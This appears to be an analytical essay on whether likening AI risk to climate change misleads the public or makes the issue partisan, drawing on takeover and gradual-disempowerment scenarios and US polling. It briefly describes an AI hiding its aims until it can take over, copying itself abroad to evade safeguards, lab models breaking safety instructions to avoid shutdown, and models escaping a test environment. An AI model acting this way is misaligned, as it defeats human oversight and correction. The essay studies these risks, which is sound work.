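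Neither number measures harm, and new abilities may take years to spread through the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this delay could make matters worse, because AI could improve quickly inside laboratories while outsiders see little change.

### Sudden takeover

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a risk "decisive" if it would arrive as an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Her main example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which someone gives a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that people might switch it off and that more computers would help, so it protects itself and takes over resources. Each gain makes it better at acquiring more, and nothing limits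 it in the way that a shortage of prey eventually limits the number of predators.

Such a takeover need not happen overnight. Bostrom used "takeoff" for the move from human-level AI to superintelligence, and defined a fast one as taking minutes or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses "slow" for a much quicker change, in which world economic output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At its usual growth of about 3% a year, the world economy takes more than 20 years to double. A specialist who predicts a slow takeoff may therefore mean one that most people would consider very fast.

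The climate analogy is misleading about decisive risk. Floods and heatwaves get worse over time, whereas an AI system that hid its aims until it could take over might do no visible damage beforehand. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, similarly wrote that nuclear weapons pose a small risk of sudden catastrophe, while climate change is a gradual process in which some catastrophe is assured and the main question is how bad it will be. Comparing an AI takeover to climate change therefore makes it sound slower than it might be, but also more certain.

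There may still be warnings. One argument in the forecasting literature is that weaker AI systems will transform the world before human-level AI arrives. In laboratory tests, models have already broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. But these warnings are about what AI can do and how it behaves, and people can dismiss them more easily than a flooded town.

### Harm that builds up

Kasirzadeh's alternative is "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She likens this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together do lasting damage.

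Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have wrecked public debate, and criminals control huge networks of hijacked household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, people no longer believe official announcements, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

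Climate change is a good model for the years before the attack and helps explain why they might cause little alarm. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that everyday use of chatbots could gradually change what people believe and how much they rely on machines, even if every answer were acceptable. A safety test that looks for bad answers would miss this. The comparison is less helpful about how those years end, because people who picture gradual warming will not expect a collapse within weeks.

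One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent.

### Losing influence without a collapse

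*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without AI systems plotting it and without a single decisive event. The paper argues that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century.

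If AI systems did most of the work, companies would pay people less, leaving them less to spend. Governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits, so they would lose less by ignoring their citizens. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to those that did not. Some remedies could backfire. For example, if the state shared out the wealth from AI, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. People might eventually be unable to influence anything important or even to get what they need to survive.

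Gradual disempowerment is the AI scenario most like climate change. Many ordinary decisions add up to a danger that nobody chose, and any country that holds back puts itself at a disadvantage. But "gradual" can mislead here too. A reader of *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up post by Kulveit, commented that the word suggests many decades, when the process might take between a few months and several years. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He thinks the loss of control would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade.

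People might also fail to notice the damage. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which the economy booms and people live comfortably while losing their say in how the world develops. A family with a rising income may not notice this loss as readily as it would notice a flooded house. They therefore want governments to track new statistics, such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

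The most important difference may be people's ability to respond. They keep their votes, savings and power to strike as climate damage grows, but under gradual disempowerment they lose these as the problem gets worse, so each year of delay leaves them less able to fix it.

Readers of the follow-up post raised serious doubts. One asked why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Another answered that workers care about relatives who can't work, but that may not reassure anyone who expects AI to replace the workers. A third could not see why everyone would die if AI systems did what their owners wanted, since at least the owners would be in control. If that objection is right, extinction is less likely, but most people would still be without power.

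Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader criticism that in both Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios every feedback makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organize, resist and fight over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist. The expectation of powerful AI could cause a sudden political break, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if it leads enough customers to withdraw their money. The online panic of September 2026, which followed one researcher's resignation post, suggests how quickly opinion can change. If Jedlička is right, even slow technical change could have abrupt consequences, including a ban.

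### Nuclear winter as an alternative

In *Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Stanford researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack compare AI to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause harvests to fail far from any explosion. Harm of this kind would arrive faster than climate change but less suddenly than an AI takeover. The researchers criticize people who equate AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack, arguing that this repeats the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race.

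Nuclear winter would develop over months and years, so comparing AI risk to it conveys urgency without suggesting that all the harm would happen at once. The comparison also directs attention to systems people depend on, such as food and trade, which suits Kasirzadeh's blackout scenario. However, nuclear winter starts with an obvious event, a war. The disruptions Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe, such as disinformation and political polarization, have no such starting point and in this respect are closer to ordinary climate change.

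### What people notice in slow change

Climate researchers call people's failure to react to gradual warming the "boiling frog" effect, after the false story that a frog will stay in a pan of water as it slowly heats up. In 2019 Frances Moore and colleagues found signs of the effect in more than two billion social media posts. Americans judged whether the weather was unusual by comparing it with recent years, so they soon stopped remarking on temperatures that would once have seemed extreme. But the tone of their posts suggested they still disliked the heat.

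*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) tested a way around this problem. The idea came partly from a Princeton student who noticed that the local lake had stopped freezing and that residents missed skating on it. In the main experiment, participants saw a chart showing either a fictional town's winter temperature each year or only whether its lake had frozen. The researchers gave both charts equally strong trends. Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town.

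Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the yes-or-no lake chart perceived a larger impact than those who saw the temperature chart. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), so the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than roughly 66% of the temperature group. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account in Springer Nature Communities, reports that the lake group even thought the temperature had changed more. Data from real lakes produced similar results.

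A follow-up study with 398 people suggested why. The researchers asked participants whether they saw the data shift at some point, and in which year. People who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a shift and agreed more on when it happened. But the underlying trend was gradual, so the researchers call the sudden shift an "illusion". One of them, Rachit Dubey, told Grist that they were "not hoodwinking people", because both charts showed the same warming.

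The result suggests that people may respond more to a list of things AI could not do before than to a rising curve. For example, several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which none had done before. That may be more striking than the rise in the top score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, from 19% to 88% in little more than a year. But a yes-or-no record can exaggerate small improvements. If the pass mark is 50%, a model that improves from 49% to 51% seems to have gained a new ability.

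The study is only indirect evidence about AI. The participants judged the effects of warming on a town, and the researchers say future work should investigate whether such charts lead to concrete action. AI progress is also closer to exponential growth than the trends in the charts are, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people underestimate exponential growth. The experiment also can't show whether the words "like climate change" make AI sound slow. Researchers testing warnings with and without the comparison could find out by also asking people how many years they think would pass before AI caused a disaster.

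### "Real, but not existential"

Some people use the climate analogy to play down AI risk. Barak Gila, a former software engineer, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI risk is like climate change because it is "real, but not existential". The post received a score of −7 and no comments, but it sets out the reasoning unusually clearly.

Gila accepts much of what worried researchers believe. He expects autonomous AI agents within a few years, thinks people will not be able to control their goals precisely, and expects companies and armies to use them heavily. He relies on safeguards to prevent a catastrophe. He says developers should not let a model act on the internet during training and testing, humans should approve important decisions, and companies should withhold models with very dangerous abilities. If an AI system still gained control of an organization and began to do harm,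 he thinks the armed forces could destroy it.

Some of this has happened. In 2026 developers limited access to models especially good at finding security flaws. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes agents that browse the web, run code and operate whole computers with less and less supervision. It warns that having a human review every step does not automatically improve the results. Military force would be of little use against a system that had copied itself to computers in many countries. So Gila's argument depends on safeguards that developers may not maintain and that a capable system might evade.

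Gila also advises anyone who puts the chance that AI kills everyone by 2035 at under 5% to stop worrying until 2030, since thousands of other clever people think the risk is higher and can worry instead. This is reasonable advice about how one person should spend their time, but it is reckless as a rule for society. A 4% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 320 million expected deaths, and someone who began to worry in 2030 would have at most five years left to act.

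Climate change does not support his conclusion either. Most climate scientists do not expect warming to cause human extinction, but they base that judgement on evidence about temperatures, crops and seas, not AI. The phrase also works only on listeners who already think humanity will survive climate change, and anyone who fears otherwise will hear the opposite message.

### Waiting for damage

A government that expects slow harm may decide to wait for clear damage before it acts. In climate policy, the harm from delay is fairly predictable, since two more years at current emissions add a little under 0.04°C of warming. But an AI law that takes two years to pass could be out of date by the time it passes. If its drafters planned for systems that could do an hour's work, it would apply to systems that could do at least 11 hours' work. The UN's scientific panel calls the underlying problem an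 "evidence dilemma", because by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to use it. When the panel's report came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

Expecting a sudden catastrophe can also mislead governments. They might prepare to shut down one rogue system while nobody watches for a slow loss of jobs, trust and influence. Voters who had heard only about a takeover might decide after a few quiet years that the warnings were false. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that if people lose control gradually, much of the work is managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs. A limit on the most powerful models would not do either of these things.

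Kasirzadeh recommends preparing for both sudden and gradual harm. She wants central oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's role in the economy to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get around such rules as the rules cost them more money.

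Governments could also decide in advance which events would trigger stricter rules, so they don't have to agree on how fast AI will advance. The lake experiment suggests using yes-or-no events, because people notice them more readily than a trend. One trigger could be a model copying itself to an outside computer without permission. But the event has to come well before the harm, so to prevent a takeover, governments may have to act on a laboratory result before anyone is hurt.

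## How did climate change become partisan, and can the comparison pass that on?

Global warming did not start as a party issue in the United States. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% sure that the recent warming was not natural variation. Two months later George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". He signed the UN climate convention in 1992, and the Senate approved it with little opposition. Even the first big defeat was bipartisan, when senators voted 95–0 in 1997 against joining any treaty that bound rich countries to cuts but exempted developing ones.

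In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, a little under half of each party's supporters said that the effects of warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans. Some Republican leaders were still trying to close the gap. John McCain, that year's presidential nominee, promised to cap emissions, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, appeared with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, in a television advertisement calling for action. In 2009 all but eight House Republicans voted against a cap. By 2011 Gingrich was calling the advertisement the dumbest thing he had done in years.

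Kahan, the Yale law professor who reanalysed the consensus-messaging data, writes that if scientists had known in 1988 what researchers now know about communicating science, "perhaps political conflict could have been avoided or at least reduced". People who warn about AI may still be able to avoid or reduce such conflict, but that depends on what divided the parties over climate.

### Why opinion follows party

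Few voters have time to read climate science, so many rely on elite cues, which are signals from party leaders or trusted commentators about which position people on their side hold. In 2012 Robert Brulle and colleagues combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into an index of American concern about climate change. Concern moved mostly with what politicians said and did and with the state of the economy. Extreme weather had no measurable effect, and publicity about the science had very little.

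Cues from the other party matter too. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared news coverage with polls and found that Republican scepticism tended to grow after Democratic politicians spoke about climate change. If they are right, Al Gore may have made some Republicans more sceptical while drawing public attention to the issue.

People also tend to doubt a problem if they dislike the remedy, which the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called solution aversion. In a 2014 experiment, they showed people a scientific statement about future warming along with a proposed response. When the response was government regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted. When it was green technology sold in a free market, 55% did. The remedy made little difference to Democrats' answers. But liberals behaved similarly on crime. Supporters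 of gun control played down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. The samples were small, so the true gap between the two Republican groups may be well below 33 points.

Kahan's explanation is that people defend their group identity. One person's opinion about warming has no effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends over the wrong opinion. It therefore makes sense for people to believe what their group believes, and those who understand more science are better at defending it. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* cites a consistent finding that the Americans with the highest science literacy were the most divided by worldview on climate risk. Critics cited in *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* complain that this theory never clearly defines culture and confuses it with political ideology. A simpler explanation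 for the finding is that people who follow the news closely know better what their party thinks.

If climate change became partisan mainly because of elite cues, then for AI the choice of speaker matters more than the choice of comparison. If solution aversion was the main cause, a speaker could safely mention climate as long as the audience found the proposed remedy acceptable. The word "climate" is itself a serious problem only if the main cause was identity.

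### How a warning about AI could pick up the division

The best evidence that mentioning climate change can polarize another issue comes from a study of Zika, a mosquito-borne virus. In 2016 Zika worried Americans of all political persuasions about equally. In *Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus*, Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017) gave a general sample of Americans different information about the virus. They had also measured participants' worldviews, by how far each person favoured hierarchy over equality and the individual over the group. Among people who read material tying Zika to global warming, feelings about the virus split along those lines. Among people who read comparable material tying it to illegal immigration, the split was reversed, with the side that was more alarmed in the global warming group now less alarmed than the other.

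According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Framing by political advocacy groups may jeopardize public understanding of Zika*, such links also "degraded their capacity to make sense of valid public health information". This suggests that people who took offence at the link stopped learning about the danger itself, which is worse than a change of mood.

The experiment shows that linking a danger to climate change can divide people who had not been divided over it, but it is less clear that an analogy would do the same. The Zika material said that warming helps spread the virus, so anyone who accepted the warning also had to accept a claim about climate change. With an analogy, someone can accept the warning about AI and still reject the comparison to climate change. The material was also full of hostile slogans and images like those that circulate online, which are much harsher than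 a passing mention in a speech.

The division could also spread through institutions and policies. An "IPCC for AI" would involve the United Nations, which many American conservatives already distrust and whose climate bodies President Trump has ordered the country to leave. Treaties, caps and tradable permits for AI would also resemble climate policy. A voter who hated the carbon cap proposed in 2009 may hear about a cap on computing power and conclude that the danger from AI is exaggerated.

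Messengers may matter at least as much. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. The effect did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats. Republicans may similarly resist a climate campaigner's arguments about AI, even if the campaigner never mentions climate.

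Distrust of regulation is a weaker obstacle for AI than the climate precedent suggests. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicted that people on the left would prefer government rules over industry self-regulation much more than people on the right would, but found only modest differences.

### What climate sceptics say about AI

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, has fought climate policy for decades. In 2006 it ran television advertisements defending carbon dioxide with the slogan "They call it pollution. We call it life." When Eric Schmidt endorsed an IPCC-style body at a forum on AI, CEI responded with *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*. In it, James Broughel, a senior fellow, wrote that the IPCC's reports were overly pessimistic and that such bodies pressed scientists into "artificial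 consensuses". He concluded that an IPCC for AI would be "a historic mistake". His colleague Jessica Melugin cited the IPCC as a good example of how global regulation fails, although the IPCC doesn't regulate anything.

Schmidt had asked for a body that would give policymakers accurate information, and the institute replied with its old case against climate science. Broughel's argument does not depend on any evidence about AI. If Schmidt had asked for an aviation-style accident investigator instead, Broughel would have needed a different argument, but he would probably have found one. Melugin wrote that global regulation was unlikely to be the answer whether or not AI posed an existential threat, and the institute opposes most regulation, so it did not need the IPCC comparison to oppose this proposal. The comparison did some harm by making the rejection easier to write, but less than if it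 had caused the rejection.

The climate-sceptic site Watts Up With That? has been less consistent. Worrall's *UN Tries to Insert itself into Calls for AI Regulation* (2026) proposed a "drawbridge theory" that established AI companies want red tape because it keeps new competitors out. In October a guest post, *Much of the AI-will-kill-us-all scare* (Watts Up With That?, 2026), blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and has funded much work on AI safety. The post called it "crazy" to fund a push for global governance of AI.

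Yet within six weeks Watts Up With That? also ran the December guest post accusing governments of hyping climate change and playing down AI. Both posts express suspicion of official motives, which can lead a reader to either conclusion about AI. Someone who thinks governments lie about warming might readily believe they are hiding something about AI.

### Advice against the comparison

In one online exchange among people who worry about AI, a participant suggested comparing AI to climate change because the comparison seemed honest and likely to persuade the left. Another replied that climate was "extremely partisan-coded", and a third feared that the comparison would make AI risk a left-wing cause that conservatives would oppose automatically.

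The second participant preferred a comparison with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. This comparison helps explain AI risk because the virus research also involves a few laboratories, a promised benefit and the possibility of an accident. But American conservatives have attacked gain-of-function research since the COVID-19 pandemic, so the comparison may only swap one party signal for another, as the Zika researchers did when they replaced warming with immigration.

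Such advice rests on guesses about how other people will react, and partisans guess badly. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) surveyed 252 Republicans and 248 Democrats about their environmental attitudes on a five-point scale. Republicans averaged 3.73, but Democrats guessed 2.16. Republicans came much closer, guessing 3.96 for Democrats, who averaged 4.15. These results suggest that a liberal who worries about AI may overestimate how many Republicans would recoil from the climate comparison. They don't show that the comparison is safe, because people can care about the environment without trusting climate campaigners.

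### Trump makes the comparison himself

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. On Monday, Trump responded with a series of posts calling fear of an AI takeover a hoax. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him calling it "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam" or the investigation into his links with Russia. *Trump Calls AI Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax* (Eastman, 2026) quotes another post, in which he wrote that the people warning about AI and data centers were "the same people" who had said climate change would extinguish the world.

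This is the strongest kind of elite cue, and advocates can't prevent it by never mentioning climate. Trump also had many other ways to make worry about AI partisan. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and that David Sacks, his AI adviser, had already blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) argues that the parties began dividing over AI in December 2025 because Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them.

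Before that, AI was largely not a partisan issue. Dror Walter, who led a 2025 study for the Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that views of AI were less polarized than views of climate science, and concluded that AI had not been politicized, "at least not yet". In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to politicize it. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and showed a randomly chosen group of them a fictitious political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation.

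A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But people responded more to the statement that went against their initial outlook, so opinions moved closer together. Political arguments about AI therefore don't have to divide people. However, the statements did not come from a real politician and dealt mainly with jobs, so the experiment lacked a party leader and a link to an older quarrel, both of which Trump's posts supplied.

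### Conservatives who worry about AI

Some prominent conservatives have warned about AI without comparing it to climate change. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck both signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The statement cites threats to freedom, dignity, national security and human survival, but does not mention climate. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* presents caution about AI as a view held by the president's supporters. It also describes an AI bill that the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn named the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, presumably to mark it as Republican.

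Others mention climate change to set AI apart from it. In *Are we ready for P(doom)?*, published in the conservative British magazine the *Spectator*, Thomas makes fun of decades of lectures about melting ice caps and then calls AI the greater threat. Readers tired of climate warnings might listen because he is visibly on their side.

Oren Cass, a conservative policy writer, is more torn. *How to Worry About AI* (Welborn, 2026) excerpts an essay in which Cass finds "eerie" echoes of 2015 in the demands for regulation, the calls for global coordination, and even a papal encyclical. He thinks neither climate change nor AI risk is a hoax, but wants a pragmatic response to both. He also admits that years of arguing against climate catastrophism may have given him a habit of rejecting any prediction of cataclysm, which would serve him poorly if one were coming. His memory of the climate debate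 has affected how he judges AI.

Focus groups run by a polling firm in July and August 2026 suggest that a specific incident moves conservatives more than warnings from AI leaders do. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which participants turned a dial to rate a message as they heard it. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. The second replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's models escaping a test environment and attacking Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

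Engagious also found some evidence of solution aversion. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but grudgingly accepted specific measures, such as government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch". Some of the men worried that China would not restrain itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which is surprising given the history of climate treaties. The firm did not assign people to scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so it can't be sure that the story made the difference.

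### What the comparison might gain on the left

People have less to learn about AI if they already accept that experts can see a slow-building danger before the public does. Hopkins (2026) writes for these readers in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't*. He describes climate change as a failure of will and AI as a failure of knowledge, and asks for AI to be treated with an urgency it is not yet getting.

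But people who care about climate are also the most likely to resent another issue that competes for attention. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common objection to the 2023 extinction statement was that other problems mattered more, and climate change came up particularly often. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call claims of an imminent AI apocalypse spurious and consider the reckless expansion of computing a bigger threat. The liberals in the focus groups also found the company chiefs fairly convincing without any mention of climate, so the comparison may persuade few more of them.

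### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to see AI risk compared to climate change and measured their responses by party. A test of one warning with and without the comparison should measure the change in the partisan gap, because the average response can hide it. The figures below are invented and assume equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

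| Support for mandatory safety tests | Warning alone | Warning with climate comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 70% | 76% | +6 points |
| Republicans | 60% | 54% | −6 points |
| Everyone | 65% | 65% | none |
| Partisan gap | 10 points | 22 points | +12 points |

A campaigner who saw only the third row would conclude that the comparison was harmless. If support instead fell by six points in both parties, the comparison would be hurting support without passing on the partisan divide over climate change.

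A third group should read a comparison with pandemics or nuclear war, to check whether any comparison puts people off. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, so a poor response from Republicans might be a reaction to the warning itself rather than to the mention of climate. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the messenger, researchers could attribute each version at random to a Republican senator, a Democratic senator or an unnamed scientist. To test solution aversion, they could vary the proposed remedy and then ask people how likely they think the danger is.

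Such a study would have to be large. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) registered an experiment on whether thinking about one's economic or cultural identity changes opinions about AI. With 800 participants in three groups, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal-sized identity groups' responses only if that difference was at least about 0.49 standard deviations. The climate consensus message shifted beliefs by 0.1 standard deviations or less. By the same calculation, a study would need about 12,500 people to detect a 0.1 difference between the parties' responses to two versions of a warning, and about 3,100 to detect a 0.2 difference.

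Trump's posts have made the experiment harder to run in the United States, because many Republicans in the "warning alone" group will already have heard that AI alarm is another climate hoax. The comparison could then seem harmless only because it had already affected that group. Researchers could ask participants at the end whether they had heard the two linked before, or repeat the study in a country where climate change divides the parties but no leader has yet linked it to AI.

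## Do opinions on AI risk follow party and climate opinions?

Polls can show when Americans began to divide over AI and how far apart they now are, though they can't replace the missing experiment. Until 2025 the partisan gap (the percentage-point difference between the two parties' supporters on a question) was usually small, and Republicans were often more worried. By late September 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans by over 20 points on some questions. That is only a little over half the gap on climate policy.

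### Republicans were often more worried at first

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. An earlier question in the same poll had quoted an open letter about AI's "profound risks", which might have made people express more concern. YouGov therefore asked another 1,000 people without the earlier question, and again got 46%.

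Liberals and conservatives hardly differed in their concern about AI ending humanity in 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, reported that year that 75% of Democratic voters and 78% of Republican voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

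Pew Research Center asks a milder question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. In 2023, about 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats said it did. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said so in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. The parties reached similar levels of concern while moving in opposite directions. Republican concern had fallen nine points in two years, and Democratic concern had risen five, after rising 15 between 2021 and 2023.

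Other surveys from late 2025 also found the parties close together. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,519 adults in which 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. Age mattered more than party, with 57% of people aged 18 to 25 giving that answer, compared with 44% of those over 65. In December, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters wanted AI developed carefully and two in ten wanted to go fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

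### The gap opens in 2026

The first sign of a partisan split over extinction came from a YouGov poll of 2,177 citizens between 18 February and 1 March. In that poll, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they were concerned that technology of any kind, not only AI, would end the human race.

Most Democrats, Republicans and independents still agreed in early summer that AI was moving too fast. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said it was advancing too quickly.

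By September, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. This put liberals 17 points ahead, whereas conservatives had been three points ahead when YouGov asked earlier. In a poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

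Opinions on the pace of AI development also began to divide by party. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The gap had been five points in the YouGov poll four months earlier, but the two polls are not quite comparable, because YouGov samples from a panel of volunteers, while AP-NORC recruits its panel at random. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a change from five points to 22, but the switch of pollster could explain some of it.

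More than half of Republicans still told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, so the September polls don't show them dismissing the danger. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican quoted in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), is an example of the rest. She thought people would overuse AI and that it could make them lazy, but said "the speed doesn't really bother me".

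### What the parties still agree on

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and the shares were similar in both parties. Republicans and Democrats also agreed about protecting workers. But Republicans cared more about competing with other countries such as China, and Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm.

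Safety rules also have very broad support. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of adults concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed this. Those totals leave little room for a party split on the standards. If Republicans are three in ten adults, 70% of them would not be opposed even if every opponent were a Republican.

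People are less united about what to give up for safety. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. So a Republican who opposes a pause may fear AI as much as a Democrat who supports one, but fear China more.

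The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the clearest view of where the parties differ because it asked the same 1,320 adults, interviewed in June and July, about many effects of AI. With party groups of this size, a gap of less than about seven points could easily be due to chance.

| Opinion, June–July 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
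| AI will be bad for the environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| AI will be bad for the accuracy of online news | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| AI will be bad for privacy | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| AI's overall effect on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 |

The widest gaps between the parties are on regulation and the environment, which they were already fighting over before ChatGPT was released. They also have a long-standing disagreement about international cooperation. In a Fox News (2026) poll in May, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Pew found in 2025 that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with a third of Republicans.

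Comparing AI to climate change is likely to make people think of environmental rules and international agreements, areas where the parties already disagree about AI. The parties share the goal of keeping AI under human control, and a speaker can explain that goal without mentioning the climate.

### How far this is from the climate divide

Climate policy is very important to 69% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans, a gap of 41 points. The widest September gap on AI risk was 24 points. When YouGov asked about technology's effect on the environment in February and March 2026, 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned, a 36-point gap that is close to the one on climate policy.

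Voters have long associated climate action with the Democrats, but they have not settled on which party should handle AI. In an April Fox News poll, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. A New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September gave Republicans a small edge (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, an AP-NORC poll found that 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

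Republican voters are divided over AI, despite the president's enthusiasm for it. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reported in May that 42% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, and another 42% thought the opposite. Only 13% wanted the federal government to stay out and leave AI to the market.

### Do the same people worry about both?

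Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about both climate change and AI, but party averages can't show whether the same people worry about both. Democrats could be more worried on average about each issue even if some of them worry only about climate change and others only about AI.

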